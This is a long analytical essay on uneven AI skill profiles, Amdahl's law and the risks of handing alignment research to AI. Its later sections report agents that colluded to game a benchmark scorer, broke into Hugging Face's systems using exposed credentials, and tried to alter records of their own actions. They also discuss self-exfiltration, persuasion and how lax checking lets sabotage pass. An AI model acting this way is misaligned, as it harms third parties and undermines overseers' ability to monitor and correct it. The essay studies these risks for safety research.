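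They then split the objective into a large part that rewards short-term prediction and a small part, with weight ε, that rewards long-term behaviour. Suppose a skill such as planning gains at most δ per step from the large part, and would gain at most M from the small part if that part had a weight of 1. Its total gain per step is at most about δ + εM. With invented values of 0.01 for both δ and ε, and 1 for M, the skill gains at most 0.02 per step. A skill that the large part rewards directly might gain 1, fifty times as much.

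According to the theory, a neglected skill starts to improve if developers add an objective that rewards it and give that objective enough weight. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can write such an objective for research judgement, which the theory can't show. Shu and Wei's paper is also mostly mathematics, and their definition of jaggedness is a poor fit for comparing AI with people, because it measures how unequal the gains are during training. Their measure would be zero if every skill gained the same amount, even though the gap between recall and judgement had not changed, and high if judgement gained most and caught up.

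Morris and colleagues also expect AI skills to remain uneven. They suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may make skills more uneven, while more or different text in the first stage of training may make them less so, but they have not tested either idea.

### Why profiles may even out

The simplest reason to expect AI skills to even out is that developers look for the worst skill and work on it. Ethan Mollick made this point in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), using the term "reverse salient". Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, used it for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Mollick's example is that AI models could already summarise a book well but made dull slides because they had to produce them by writing code. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and slides improved almost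 at once after years of poor results.

If progress comes in such jumps, b is not constant, but the formula still works with the average rate. Suppose judgement stays at −2 for three years and then reaches human level in the fourth. Its average gain is half a unit a year, and a strongest skill that starts at +3 and gains one unit a year will be at +7 by then. A late jump doesn't undo the lead that built up while the weak skill was stuck.

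Mollick still expects jaggedness to remain a big part of AI, partly because models don't permanently learn from new tasks, which may be hard to fix. He contrasts his view with that of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI to grow so fast that its relative weaknesses will stop mattering, because it will be better than any person even at those. Pueyo's view is compatible with the argument from uneven skills. If a system's worst skill is superhuman, its best skills must already have been further ahead when that skill reached human level.

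Another reason is that skills improve together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks and looked for the single number per model that best accounts for its scores. On five benchmarks, this number accounted for 90% of the differences between the 19 models with complete results. In tests of people, the equivalent figure is usually 40% to 60%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% for more recent leading models.

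Krakauer warns that his figure partly reflects the order in which companies released the models, since early ones are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. He also found signs that skills are becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The last group has only four models, so this decline may be due to chance. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves few differences between models to explain.

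Profiles can become more uneven even when the share is 100%. Suppose that over three generations a model's recall goes from +3 to +4 to +5 and its judgement from −2 to −1.9 to −1.8. One number per model predicts both skills exactly, but the gap between them grows from 5 to 6.8. Shared gains are evidence that a weak skill is unlikely to stand still while the others improve, but not that it improves faster than the strong ones, which it must do for the gap to narrow.

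Strong skills may also reach a ceiling. A model can't recall more than has ever been written down, and a program can't run faster than its hardware allows. If recall in the half-speed example stopped at +3.5, the lead at the crossing point would be 3.5 instead of 7. How high these ceilings are is an open question. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a CSET workshop with AI company staff and outside experts, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is even possible for AI to far exceed people at coding, experimental design, business strategy or social engineering. Speed probably has a much higher ceiling than recall, because a company with enough computing power can run more copies.

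The boldest argument that AI skills will even out is that AI will fix its own weaknesses, but this would mostly happen after the crossing point. Toner describes people who think that once AI can automate AI research, it will get good at whatever it is bad at, and she says they might be right. Morris and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced system might eliminate its own deficits. By the time a system can do this, it has already automated AI research, and developers will have had to decide whether to trust it while its skills were uneven.

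The evidence for lasting unevenness is stronger for choosing research questions than for other research skills. In the comparison with Jim Snyder's work, models improved much more at designing studies than at choosing questions. But Claude Fable 5.1 beat Snyder at choosing questions, so b for this skill is evidently not zero.

### Making up for a weak skill

Ben Millwood's chess and Go examples suggest that a system may not need its weakest skill to reach human level. If research doesn't require human-level judgement, a system could be ready while its judgement is still e below the baseline, and its strongest skill would then be at s + a × (d − e)/b. With the earlier numbers and equal rates, a system that could manage with judgement at −1 would be ready after one year instead of two, with its strongest skill at +4 instead of +5.

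Chess programs could replace intuition with deep search because the rules determine exactly which positions are wins. Research has no such rules, so the success of an AI researcher that tries every promising direction depends on how well it can filter the results.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system with poor judgement tries 1,000 ideas, of which 1 in 50 is good. If its filter accepts 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, it keeps 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones. If the filter accepts only 1 bad idea in 1,000, it keeps the same 18 good ideas and about one bad one. This is why trying many ideas and filtering them suits a search for faster code, where a timer and correctness tests do the filtering. When the only filter is someone's opinion about whether a result matters, filtering requires the good judgement the system lacks.

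The trials also use computing power. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the shadow evaluations used most of its computing budget on them and had little left for its best idea.

The Go programs still had their weakness after they started winning. A research system that makes up for poor judgement with speed could likewise do good work for months and then fail badly on a question where its method doesn't apply. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AI matches humans in general ability.

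### When the weakest skill sets the pace

The opposite possibility is that a weak skill holds back everything else. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share w of the work still goes at human speed and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If people still do a fifth of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, research goes 4.6 times faster. Making the AI 5,000 times faster on its part raises this only to 5, so a much larger lead in the strongest skills adds little while people do the remaining fifth. Once the AI can do that fifth too, at 50 times human speed, research goes from 4.6 times to 50 times faster. Research may therefore look only moderately fast until shortly before the crossing point, then speed up sharply.

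Mollick gives an example in which AI could do all but a tiny part of the work. In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous summaries of all the medical studies on a question. They estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open some supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Although these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, they still prevented full automation.

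Something similar has happened with software at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that reviewing code has become the constraint there. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Claude was by then writing most of the company's code, so this is roughly what one would expect from Amdahl's law. However, the assessment is the company's own, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could have the same effect as a weak skill.

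A model that can't replace researchers may still speed them up a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for leaving out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Under Amdahl's law, if people's share of the work falls from a fifth to a twentieth, an AI that does the rest 50 times faster speeds up the whole process about 14 times, even though its weakest skill is still below human level.

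Toner and colleagues found that experts at the workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how this would go. They describe four:

- **Explosion.** AI automates more and more of the work, and each improvement helps it overcome the next obstacle. Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI automates more and more of the work, but each further advance takes so much more effort that progress levels off.
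- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some tasks, such as coding, but not others, such as devising whole new research programmes. People's work on the latter sets the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** AI automates today's tasks, and people then find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

The lead would be larger if research kept requiring new kinds of work, because each one would delay the crossing point while the old skills kept improving. If judgement reached human level after two years and researchers then found they needed another skill, at which the system stood at −2, the crossing point would move to year four. By then, a skill that started at +3 and gained one point a year would be at +7.

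The workshop also concluded that new evidence may not settle which view is right. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic takes it as a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist blames poor software that someone will soon fix.

### Automating research and beating every expert

People who disagree about how capable an AI researcher has to be often have different stages in mind. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (late 2024) separates some of these stages. He measures an AI system by how much it speeds up the labour in AI research. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as making its employees work three times faster would be if the company had only the AI systems available in January 2023.

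| Level | How capable it would seem | Overall speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Like a weak junior engineer, but very knowledgeable and very fast, and sometimes really stupid | About 1.6 times |
| 10x AI | Like a median engineer at a top AI company, still somewhat less robust than a person | About 3.2 times |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at most five times as expensive | Very unclear, with some rough estimates around 15 times |

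The third column is smaller than the labour speed-up because AI progress also needs computing power. Greenblatt assumed that two fifths of progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing, which faster researchers don't speed up. If labour goes x times faster, and c is the fraction of the extra speed that researchers lose while waiting for experiments, overall progress speeds up by

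0.4 × ((x − 1) × (1 − c) + 1) + 0.6

With x = 3 and c = 0.25, this gives 1.6. If we treat the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March as a 4x labour speed-up and keep c at 0.25, the overall speed-up is about 1.9. Both inputs are uncertain, but the calculation shows how a large gain per researcher can produce a modest one for the field.

In Greenblatt's levels, an uneven system becomes useful well before it matches people at everything. His 3x AI is far beyond people in knowledge and speed, but its engineering resembles that of a weak new recruit, which is close to the assistant Leike described to Filan. Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. He thinks this probably comes before AI that dominates top experts, because dominating them requires fixing every remaining deficiency, including in areas such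 as vision that research may not need.

The strongest skill's lead would differ between these two moments. Suppose that, relative to human level, the strongest skill is at +3, the weakest research skill is at −2 and vision is at −4, and that every skill gains one unit a year. The strongest skill will be at +5 when the system has every research skill and at +7 when it can also see as well as people. Someone who expects a "human-level" system to match people at everything is therefore expecting a system that arrives later, and has a larger lead in its strongest skill, than one that can do research.

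Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, divides the same period differently on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen if an AI company lost all its people or all its AI. At "adequacy", AI systems could make some progress without people, however slowly and clumsily. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the company more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the company would make faster progress without people.

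Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy but probably not there, and that a company relying only on today's agents would be stuck within weeks. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She thinks people will probably still be better at many important subtasks at parity, so the crossing point would come later, even though AI would already contribute more to the research than people do. She also doubts anyone will notice when AI research first becomes adequate, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

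## Deciding which superhuman skills make the system dangerous

A large lead over people is dangerous in some skills and harmless in others. A system 7 standard deviations better than people at translation would not be worrying, but one 2 standard deviations better than professional hackers at hacking might be. Anyone assessing a research assistant has to work out which of its strong skills could cause serious harm, and whether it would still be useful without them.

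Leike took this view in 2023, when Filan asked him whether superhuman skills would be a problem for OpenAI's plan. He said a system that knows a lot of facts isn't particularly scary. He worried about systems that can lie coherently, or pretend to want one thing while wanting another. He also worried about self-exfiltration, in which a model breaks through its developer's security and copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a computer elsewhere. A model might also persuade an engineer with access to the weights to send them out. Leike proposed measuring how good a model is at these skills and comparing that with how much it helps with alignment research.

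On this view, the plan is reasonably safe if models become helpful well before they become good at deceiving people and escaping. Leike called this an empirical question because it is hard to know what order skills will appear in as developers build larger models.

Ben Millwood's rule is that a weakness is reassuring only if the danger depends on the missing ability. A model that picks dull research questions may still be able to break into a computer. But most serious harm takes several skills at once, so lacking one of them may be enough to prevent it. A model that writes excellent attack code but loses track of its work after an hour can't carry out a week-long attack. Millwood suspected, though, that the main thing missing might be memory between sessions, which ordinary software around the model can supply.

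### Skills that serve both purposes

The table applies Leike's comparison to nine skills. Nobody has measured most of these things, so the ratings are judgements about what each kind of work involves.

| Skill | Use in alignment research | Use in doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of AI papers | High | Low |
| Choosing research questions | High | Low |
| Writing code quickly | High | Medium, as part of an attack |
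| Knowing how developers train, test and monitor AI | High | High |
| Planning over weeks | High in a handover, low for bounded tasks | High |
| Cooperating with other copies | High in a handover, low for bounded tasks | High |
| Finding security holes | Medium, for testing safeguards | High |
| Persuading people | Low | High |
| Recall of laboratory methods for viruses | Almost none | High, in the hands of a person who wants a weapon |

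Leike's answer about recall covers only the danger from a system that acts on its own, which needs no virology to lie or escape. A person who wants to make a weapon is a separate danger, and recall is the skill that would help them. Models already beat the experts on SecureBio's tests, but a laboratory that studies AI safety can block such answers with almost no effect on its own work.

Skills that are useful for both research and causing harm are a bigger problem. Alignment research requires knowing how developers train, test and monitor AI systems, and a model would need the same knowledge to pass a safety test dishonestly. No filter can separate the two uses. Long-term planning and cooperation are easier to do without, as long as the system remains an assistant with bounded tasks. This is a safety reason to prefer Leike's first arrangement, in which a person reads each result, to handing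 the research over.

The evidence for a lasting weakness is strongest for choosing research questions, a skill that has little use in an attack. The system's weakness at this skill delays the crossing point without making the system much safer in the meantime.

### The range between useful and dangerous

Leike's comparison is favorable if there is a period when systems help a great deal but cannot yet do the worst harm. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot". Systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to develop AI safely, if people can get them to do the work, but cannot disempower humanity given the safeguards around them. He calls the range beyond it the "spicy zone", where systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to.

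Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help now. Companies will use AI labour to make AI more capable, and if safety research relies on people alone, it will probably fall behind unless companies also slow down a lot. Besides alignment research, he counts work such as securing computers, watching for escaped AI systems, forecasting, and helping rivals agree on limits. These tasks need different skills, so each may have its own sweet spot, where AI is capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous.

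Carlsmith describes a sweet spot in which AI systems are very useful but can't yet disempower people. He doubts that it will last, and isn't sure that it exists. Systems may become able to disempower people before they become very useful, companies may pass through the range too quickly to benefit, or people may fail to get good work out of the systems while they are in it. Slowing down inside the range would help more than slowing down earlier, because each extra month would come with a lot of AI help. But Carlsmith concedes that if the plan is to race to the edge of danger and then slow down, people may doubt that anyone will slow down in time.

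The sweet spot is easiest to picture on a single scale of capability, with one mark for "useful" and a higher one for "dangerous". A commenter on the essay called the single scale an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith defended it as a trade-off between simplicity and subtlety. For a system with uneven skills, it leaves out what matters most. Such a system is useful for a task once the last of the skills the task requires is good enough. It is dangerous once it has every skill for at least one way of doing harm, whatever it lacks for the others. If t is the time until a skill reaches the level required, then

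time until useful = the largest t among the skills the task needs

time until dangerous = the smallest, over all ways of doing harm, of the largest t among the skills that way needs

Suppose, for illustration, that every skill improves by one unit a year and that the table below shows the last skill to reach the level each purpose requires.

| Purpose | Last skill to arrive | Level today | Level needed | Years |
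|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with bounded tasks | Reading results | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Handover | Research judgement | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Escape by breaking into computers | Planning over weeks | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Escape by talking an employee into helping | Keeping up a lie | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The system is useful as an assistant today and becomes dangerous in a year, when it can talk an employee into helping it escape. Its sweet spot as an assistant therefore lasts one year. A handover has no sweet spot because it isn't possible until year two. Now suppose the laboratory requires several people to consent before the weights are copied, and that fooling all of them takes a level of +2. Neither way of escaping is then possible until year three, so the handover gains a sweet spot of one year. The sweet spot thus depends on the safeguards as well as the system, and blocking the easiest way of doing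 harm lengthens it with the least effort.

A very strong skill can reduce the need for a weak one. A system that needs a month to break out of a laboratory's network has to plan and stay hidden for that month, while one that can do it in ten minutes hardly has to plan at all. The size of the lead therefore matters even when some of the skills needed for harm are still poor. The calculation above leaves this out because it counts only the last skill to arrive, so it gives the same result whether the system's hacking is at +3 or +30.

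### Whether a helpful system is already dangerous

In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) gave a 2% chance that AI companies will find and stay within a capability range where a system can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. He was responding to Ryan Greenblatt's scenario in which AI systems outperform top experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research.

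Instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, and a system that asked a person about each one would never finish anything. A system that can work out what people mean by "doing the right thing" must be good at understanding and reconciling competing aims, and Rogero expects it to be equally good at understanding its own. An AI doing alignment research would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems. If its aims differed from its developers', it would very likely find out, and Rogero is over 90% confident that it would then be smart enough to wonder why it should help. He thinks a system that couldn't notice the difference probably couldn't do the research either.

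Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he expects people to get useful work from the system even if it knows it is misaligned. Rogero suspects that any AI smart enough to solve alignment could also escape the safeguards, but he left that argument for later. Leike's measurements could help with this part of the disagreement, because it depends on how the system's skill at hacking and deception compares with the strength of the safeguards.

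Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with much of this. He thinks systems like those in his scenario could probably take over the world if people deployed them widely for several years without strong safeguards. But he asked why Rogero assumes their aims would be misaligned, since he considers it reasonably likely that such systems would not scheme against people even after coming to understand their own motives. Rogero answered that if people knew how to build a powerful system with the right aims, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt replied that a system only just capable enough to take over the research may be much easier to align than one far more capable than people.

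That response depends on the size of the lead. If a necessary skill lags so far behind that the others are wildly superhuman by the time it is good enough, nobody will ever have a system that is only just capable enough. Greenblatt recognises this but thinks that probably no necessary skill will lag that far, especially if developers work on the weak ones. In terms of the lead formula, he expects d/b to be small, and the evidence on choosing research questions is too thin to say whether he is right. Simon Lermen, another commenter, argued that if alignment takes breakthroughs of genius, the system has to be much better before it is useful, which shrinks the sweet spot.

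A helpful system could also do harm without escaping or lying, by making AI development go faster than people can handle. Leike himself pointed out that a model good enough to take over much of alignment research could also do ordinary AI research and help produce a much more capable successor. He gave two reasons for thinking the risk manageable. First, large training runs take months, and people can use the current system in the meantime. Second, far more people already work on making AI more capable than on alignment, so the same amount of AI help would make a larger difference to alignment. For example, if 5,000 people work on capability and 250 on alignment, and AI systems add the work of 1,000 researchers to each, capability research has 1.2 times as much labour as before and alignment research has five times as much.

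The example works only if both sides get equal help, and the Superalignment team reportedly never got its promised share of computing power. Carlsmith's practical worries include too little investment and the possibility that the skills needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to speed up AI development. The tests of research skills support the second worry, because systems do best on tasks where they have a score to improve, and much alignment work has no such score.

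### Uneven skills as a danger and as a safeguard

Morris and colleagues argue that an uneven skill profile could make a system either more or less dangerous than a smooth one. A system with superhuman coding or scientific reasoning but little sense of context has what they call the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend that carries out its orders literally. It might pursue a narrowly defined goal without foreseeing the consequences. But a very uneven system may also be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields without people to fill the gaps.

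Both arguments can be true of the same system, because a lack of common sense makes accidents more likely, while a lack of broad skills makes a deliberate takeover harder. Morris and colleagues think a very uneven system arguably poses less risk of people losing control than one with even skills, because of its limitations and the closer human oversight they would probably bring.

But the jaggedness index is then a poor measure of danger, even though they hope it will be useful for safety. They say that large changes in the index as skills drift apart may be an early sign of trouble. They also say that if a model's weakest skills improve and become more even, it may be developing the broad ability that complex attacks require. A safety team that followed both suggestions would raise the alarm whether the index rose or fell. Their other suggestion, to look at which skills spike, is more useful.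 They compare a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is good at cyberattacks but easy for users to trick into misbehaving. These two models could have the same index but need different safeguards.

### Persuasion

Persuasion, which is on Leike's list, is the dangerous skill with the best evidence comparing AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who chatted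 with an AI about something neutral.

| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for three weeks, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, the best individual, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the two experiments with debaters.

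Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what share of new people of each type would beat the AI. The highest figure for any group was 0.09%, so on a bell curve the AI stands at least 3.1 standard deviations above the average of every group included in the estimate. That lead is larger than the +2 or so for virology and exceeds the limit of 3 that Morris and colleagues suggest for their index. The lead looks so large partly because people differ little at this task. The debaters were so alike that the researchers couldn't measure the spread among them and used a figure from the other groups instead. In points, the AI moved opinions roughly one and a half times as far as a champion debater did.

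The AI's lead came from its speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

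This makes persuasion unusually easy to limit. A laboratory could let an assistant write at any length about experiments but require short, slow messages when it requests more access or permission to do something risky. A supervisor who read long, dense reports from the system on whether to trust it would be in the same position as the participants who faced the unrestricted AI.

The experiments are only indirect evidence of whether an AI could persuade an engineer to leak a model's weights. The participants were strangers taking an online survey, and changing their answers had no consequences for them. In the fourth experiment, they could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, against 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. That is a small sum, whereas an engineer who leaks a model's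 weights risks a career. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the effect of human persuaders had disappeared. A research assistant talks to its supervisors every day, and nobody has measured the effect of such repeated contact.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July. When the investigators say that an agent believed something, they mostly mean that the agent wrote it in the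 reasoning it produces before acting.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and use a particular weakness in a program. The people who made the benchmark estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

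Within hours, agents on the board had found a trick for producing the correct answer to any task. They didn't simply submit the answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of this and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

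On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might show how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon, hundreds of them were moving deeper into the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined in, and about 700 took part overall. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

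About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for this test to measure what the models could do. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how often a normal research assistant would do this, but better evidence about what the underlying skills make possible.

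Wijk and colleagues think that many copies working together reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. A developer who tests one copy at a time will therefore underestimate the skills the system would have in a handover, when thousands of copies might work side by side. The incident doesn't show that each agent was better than a good human hacker, because nobody gave people the same task. As with the translation of Bun, much of the agents' strength came from their number and speed.

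### Strong skills with poor judgement

The intrusion looks like the Golem Problem. Hundreds of capable agents attacked a company to find out how a test was marked, and they were wrong about the marking. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

Much of the report doesn't fit this reading. The mistake about the scorer was reasonable, and a careful human cheat might have made it too. The task instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any approach other than the intended one, and the agents had also read the published paper about the benchmark. They tried to check their belief by having some agents submit their work and send back whatever they could learn.

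Wijk and colleagues also found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious. Better understanding might have stopped the others if they had lacked the common sense to see the problem, but they saw it and carried on. The main failure was therefore in their aims, and making them smarter would not fix that.

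The leading coordinator's judgement was poor in another sense. It sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's computers and the test programs, though it noted that there probably was none, and it dropped the idea when they found nothing. A search this unlikely to succeed may be worth trying for an agent that has a large budget and cares only about its score, but it is a terrible decision if the harm to Hugging Face also counts.

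Millwood's rule should allow that a weakness can cause harm as well as limit it. The agents' false belief about the scorer was a weakness, but it did not make them safer. If they had known how the scoring worked, they would probably have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone.

The agents also didn't need people to fill the gaps in their skills. Agents that ran short of budget passed their notes to others with more, and agents with a useful skill took on work for those without it. The group sometimes broke down into conflict, but it kept a project going for days without help from people. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents had dropped promising research ideas after a few quick tests. The agents on the message board had a clear goal, which was a passing score, and most were copies of a model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

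Some of this behaviour came from skills that a laboratory would want in a research assistant. One researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from the board as instructions. Research also resembles ExploitGym in that many of its problems turn out to have no solution of the expected kind. An assistant that responds to such a problem by trying to make its result look right would be dangerous in a safety laboratory even if it never gained access to outside systems.

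### What the agents understood about being watched

A system can deliberately deceive its developers only if it knows when they are testing it and what they can see. The ExploitGym agents knew they were being tested and on which test, and they reasoned in detail about what an examiner would look at. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials.

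The models misunderstood the monitoring in important ways. They expected an examiner who didn't exist. They also showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone recorded it at all. OpenAI did record it, and Wijk and colleagues read it. This weakness does reassure under Millwood's rule, since a system can hardly keep a plan secret while writing it down for its overseers. It would stop being reassuring as soon as a model learned that people read its reasoning, and published accounts of the incident could teach later models that they do.

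The agents seem to have been trying to fool a program, which differs from the lying that worried Leike. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the report, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly. He also confirmed that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's first account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Both motives amount to cheating, but the later account describes a longer and more deliberate effort.

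These conclusions about motive are less certain than the counts of messages and agents. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the report may be too charitable about deception. It may also overstate how impressive the agents' coordination was. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt says he had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change.

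The Decoder reports that, before the intrusion, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her estimate is an impression and depends on how much she thinks was still missing. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and those still running when they lost access seem to have had no wider plan. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

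## Choosing the research tasks and checking the results

A laboratory can reduce the danger from a system's strong skills by limiting its access to computers and people. To guard against its weak skills, the laboratory needs to choose the system's tasks and check the results. Before the crossing point, this is necessary because the system is worse than people at some of the work. After it, the system can do every part of the job, but its overseers still need to find out whether it did the job well and honestly.

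### Handing over one kind of task at a time

Filan asked Leike what an automated alignment researcher would look like, and suggested that OpenAI would automate one type of task across the whole team, then the next, rather than replace employees one by one. Leike agreed, and expected people to concentrate on whatever the system could not yet do. This approach suits a system with uneven skills, because a laboratory can hand over each type of task once the system is good enough at it.

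Leike divided the tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine-learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. He expected the whole field to automate this work, whatever safety researchers did. The second is specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would help people supervise AI systems better. He wanted his team to concentrate on automating this second group. He thought help would matter most there because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising. That disagreement also makes the results harder to check.

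He also hoped that people could check small steps instead of whole projects. In OpenAI's work on mathematics, training models on human ratings of every step of a solution worked better than marking only the final answer. Leike said it was very unclear whether this approach would keep up with training on final results in the long run. Steps that are each acceptable may also add up to an unacceptable whole. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

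Leike expected the first automated researcher to help align the next version of itself rather than start on superintelligence straight away. The next version would then take on harder problems.

### The price of checking

Suppose AI systems do a share p of the work, measured in the hours people would have needed for it. Suppose also that checking a result takes a fraction c of the hours a person would have needed to produce it. If the AI's own working time is negligible, people still spend 1 − p of the original hours on their own tasks and p × c on checking, so research speeds up by

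1 / ((1 − p) + p × c)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the time people spend checking in place of the time the AI spends working.

| Share of work automated | No checking | Checking takes 1% of the original time | Checking takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 9.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 9.2 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 91 times | 9.9 times |

If checking takes a fraction c of the original research time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/c, however much of the work the AI does. If checking takes a tenth of the time, for example, research goes at most ten times faster.

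A laboratory therefore gains more speed by dropping the checks as it automates more of its work. If the checks take 10% as long as the work did before automation, dropping them would make the laboratory twice as fast with 90% of the work automated, 11 times as fast with 99%, and about 100 times as fast with 99.9%.

Nobody has to announce such a decision. If reviewers start skimming, c can slip from 0.1 to 0.01, and the only visible change is that the laboratory gets more done. Checking a random tenth of the results has the same effect on speed. Sampling works well for frequent mistakes, but if one result in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, a reviewer who reads a tenth of them has a 10% chance of even opening the sabotaged one.

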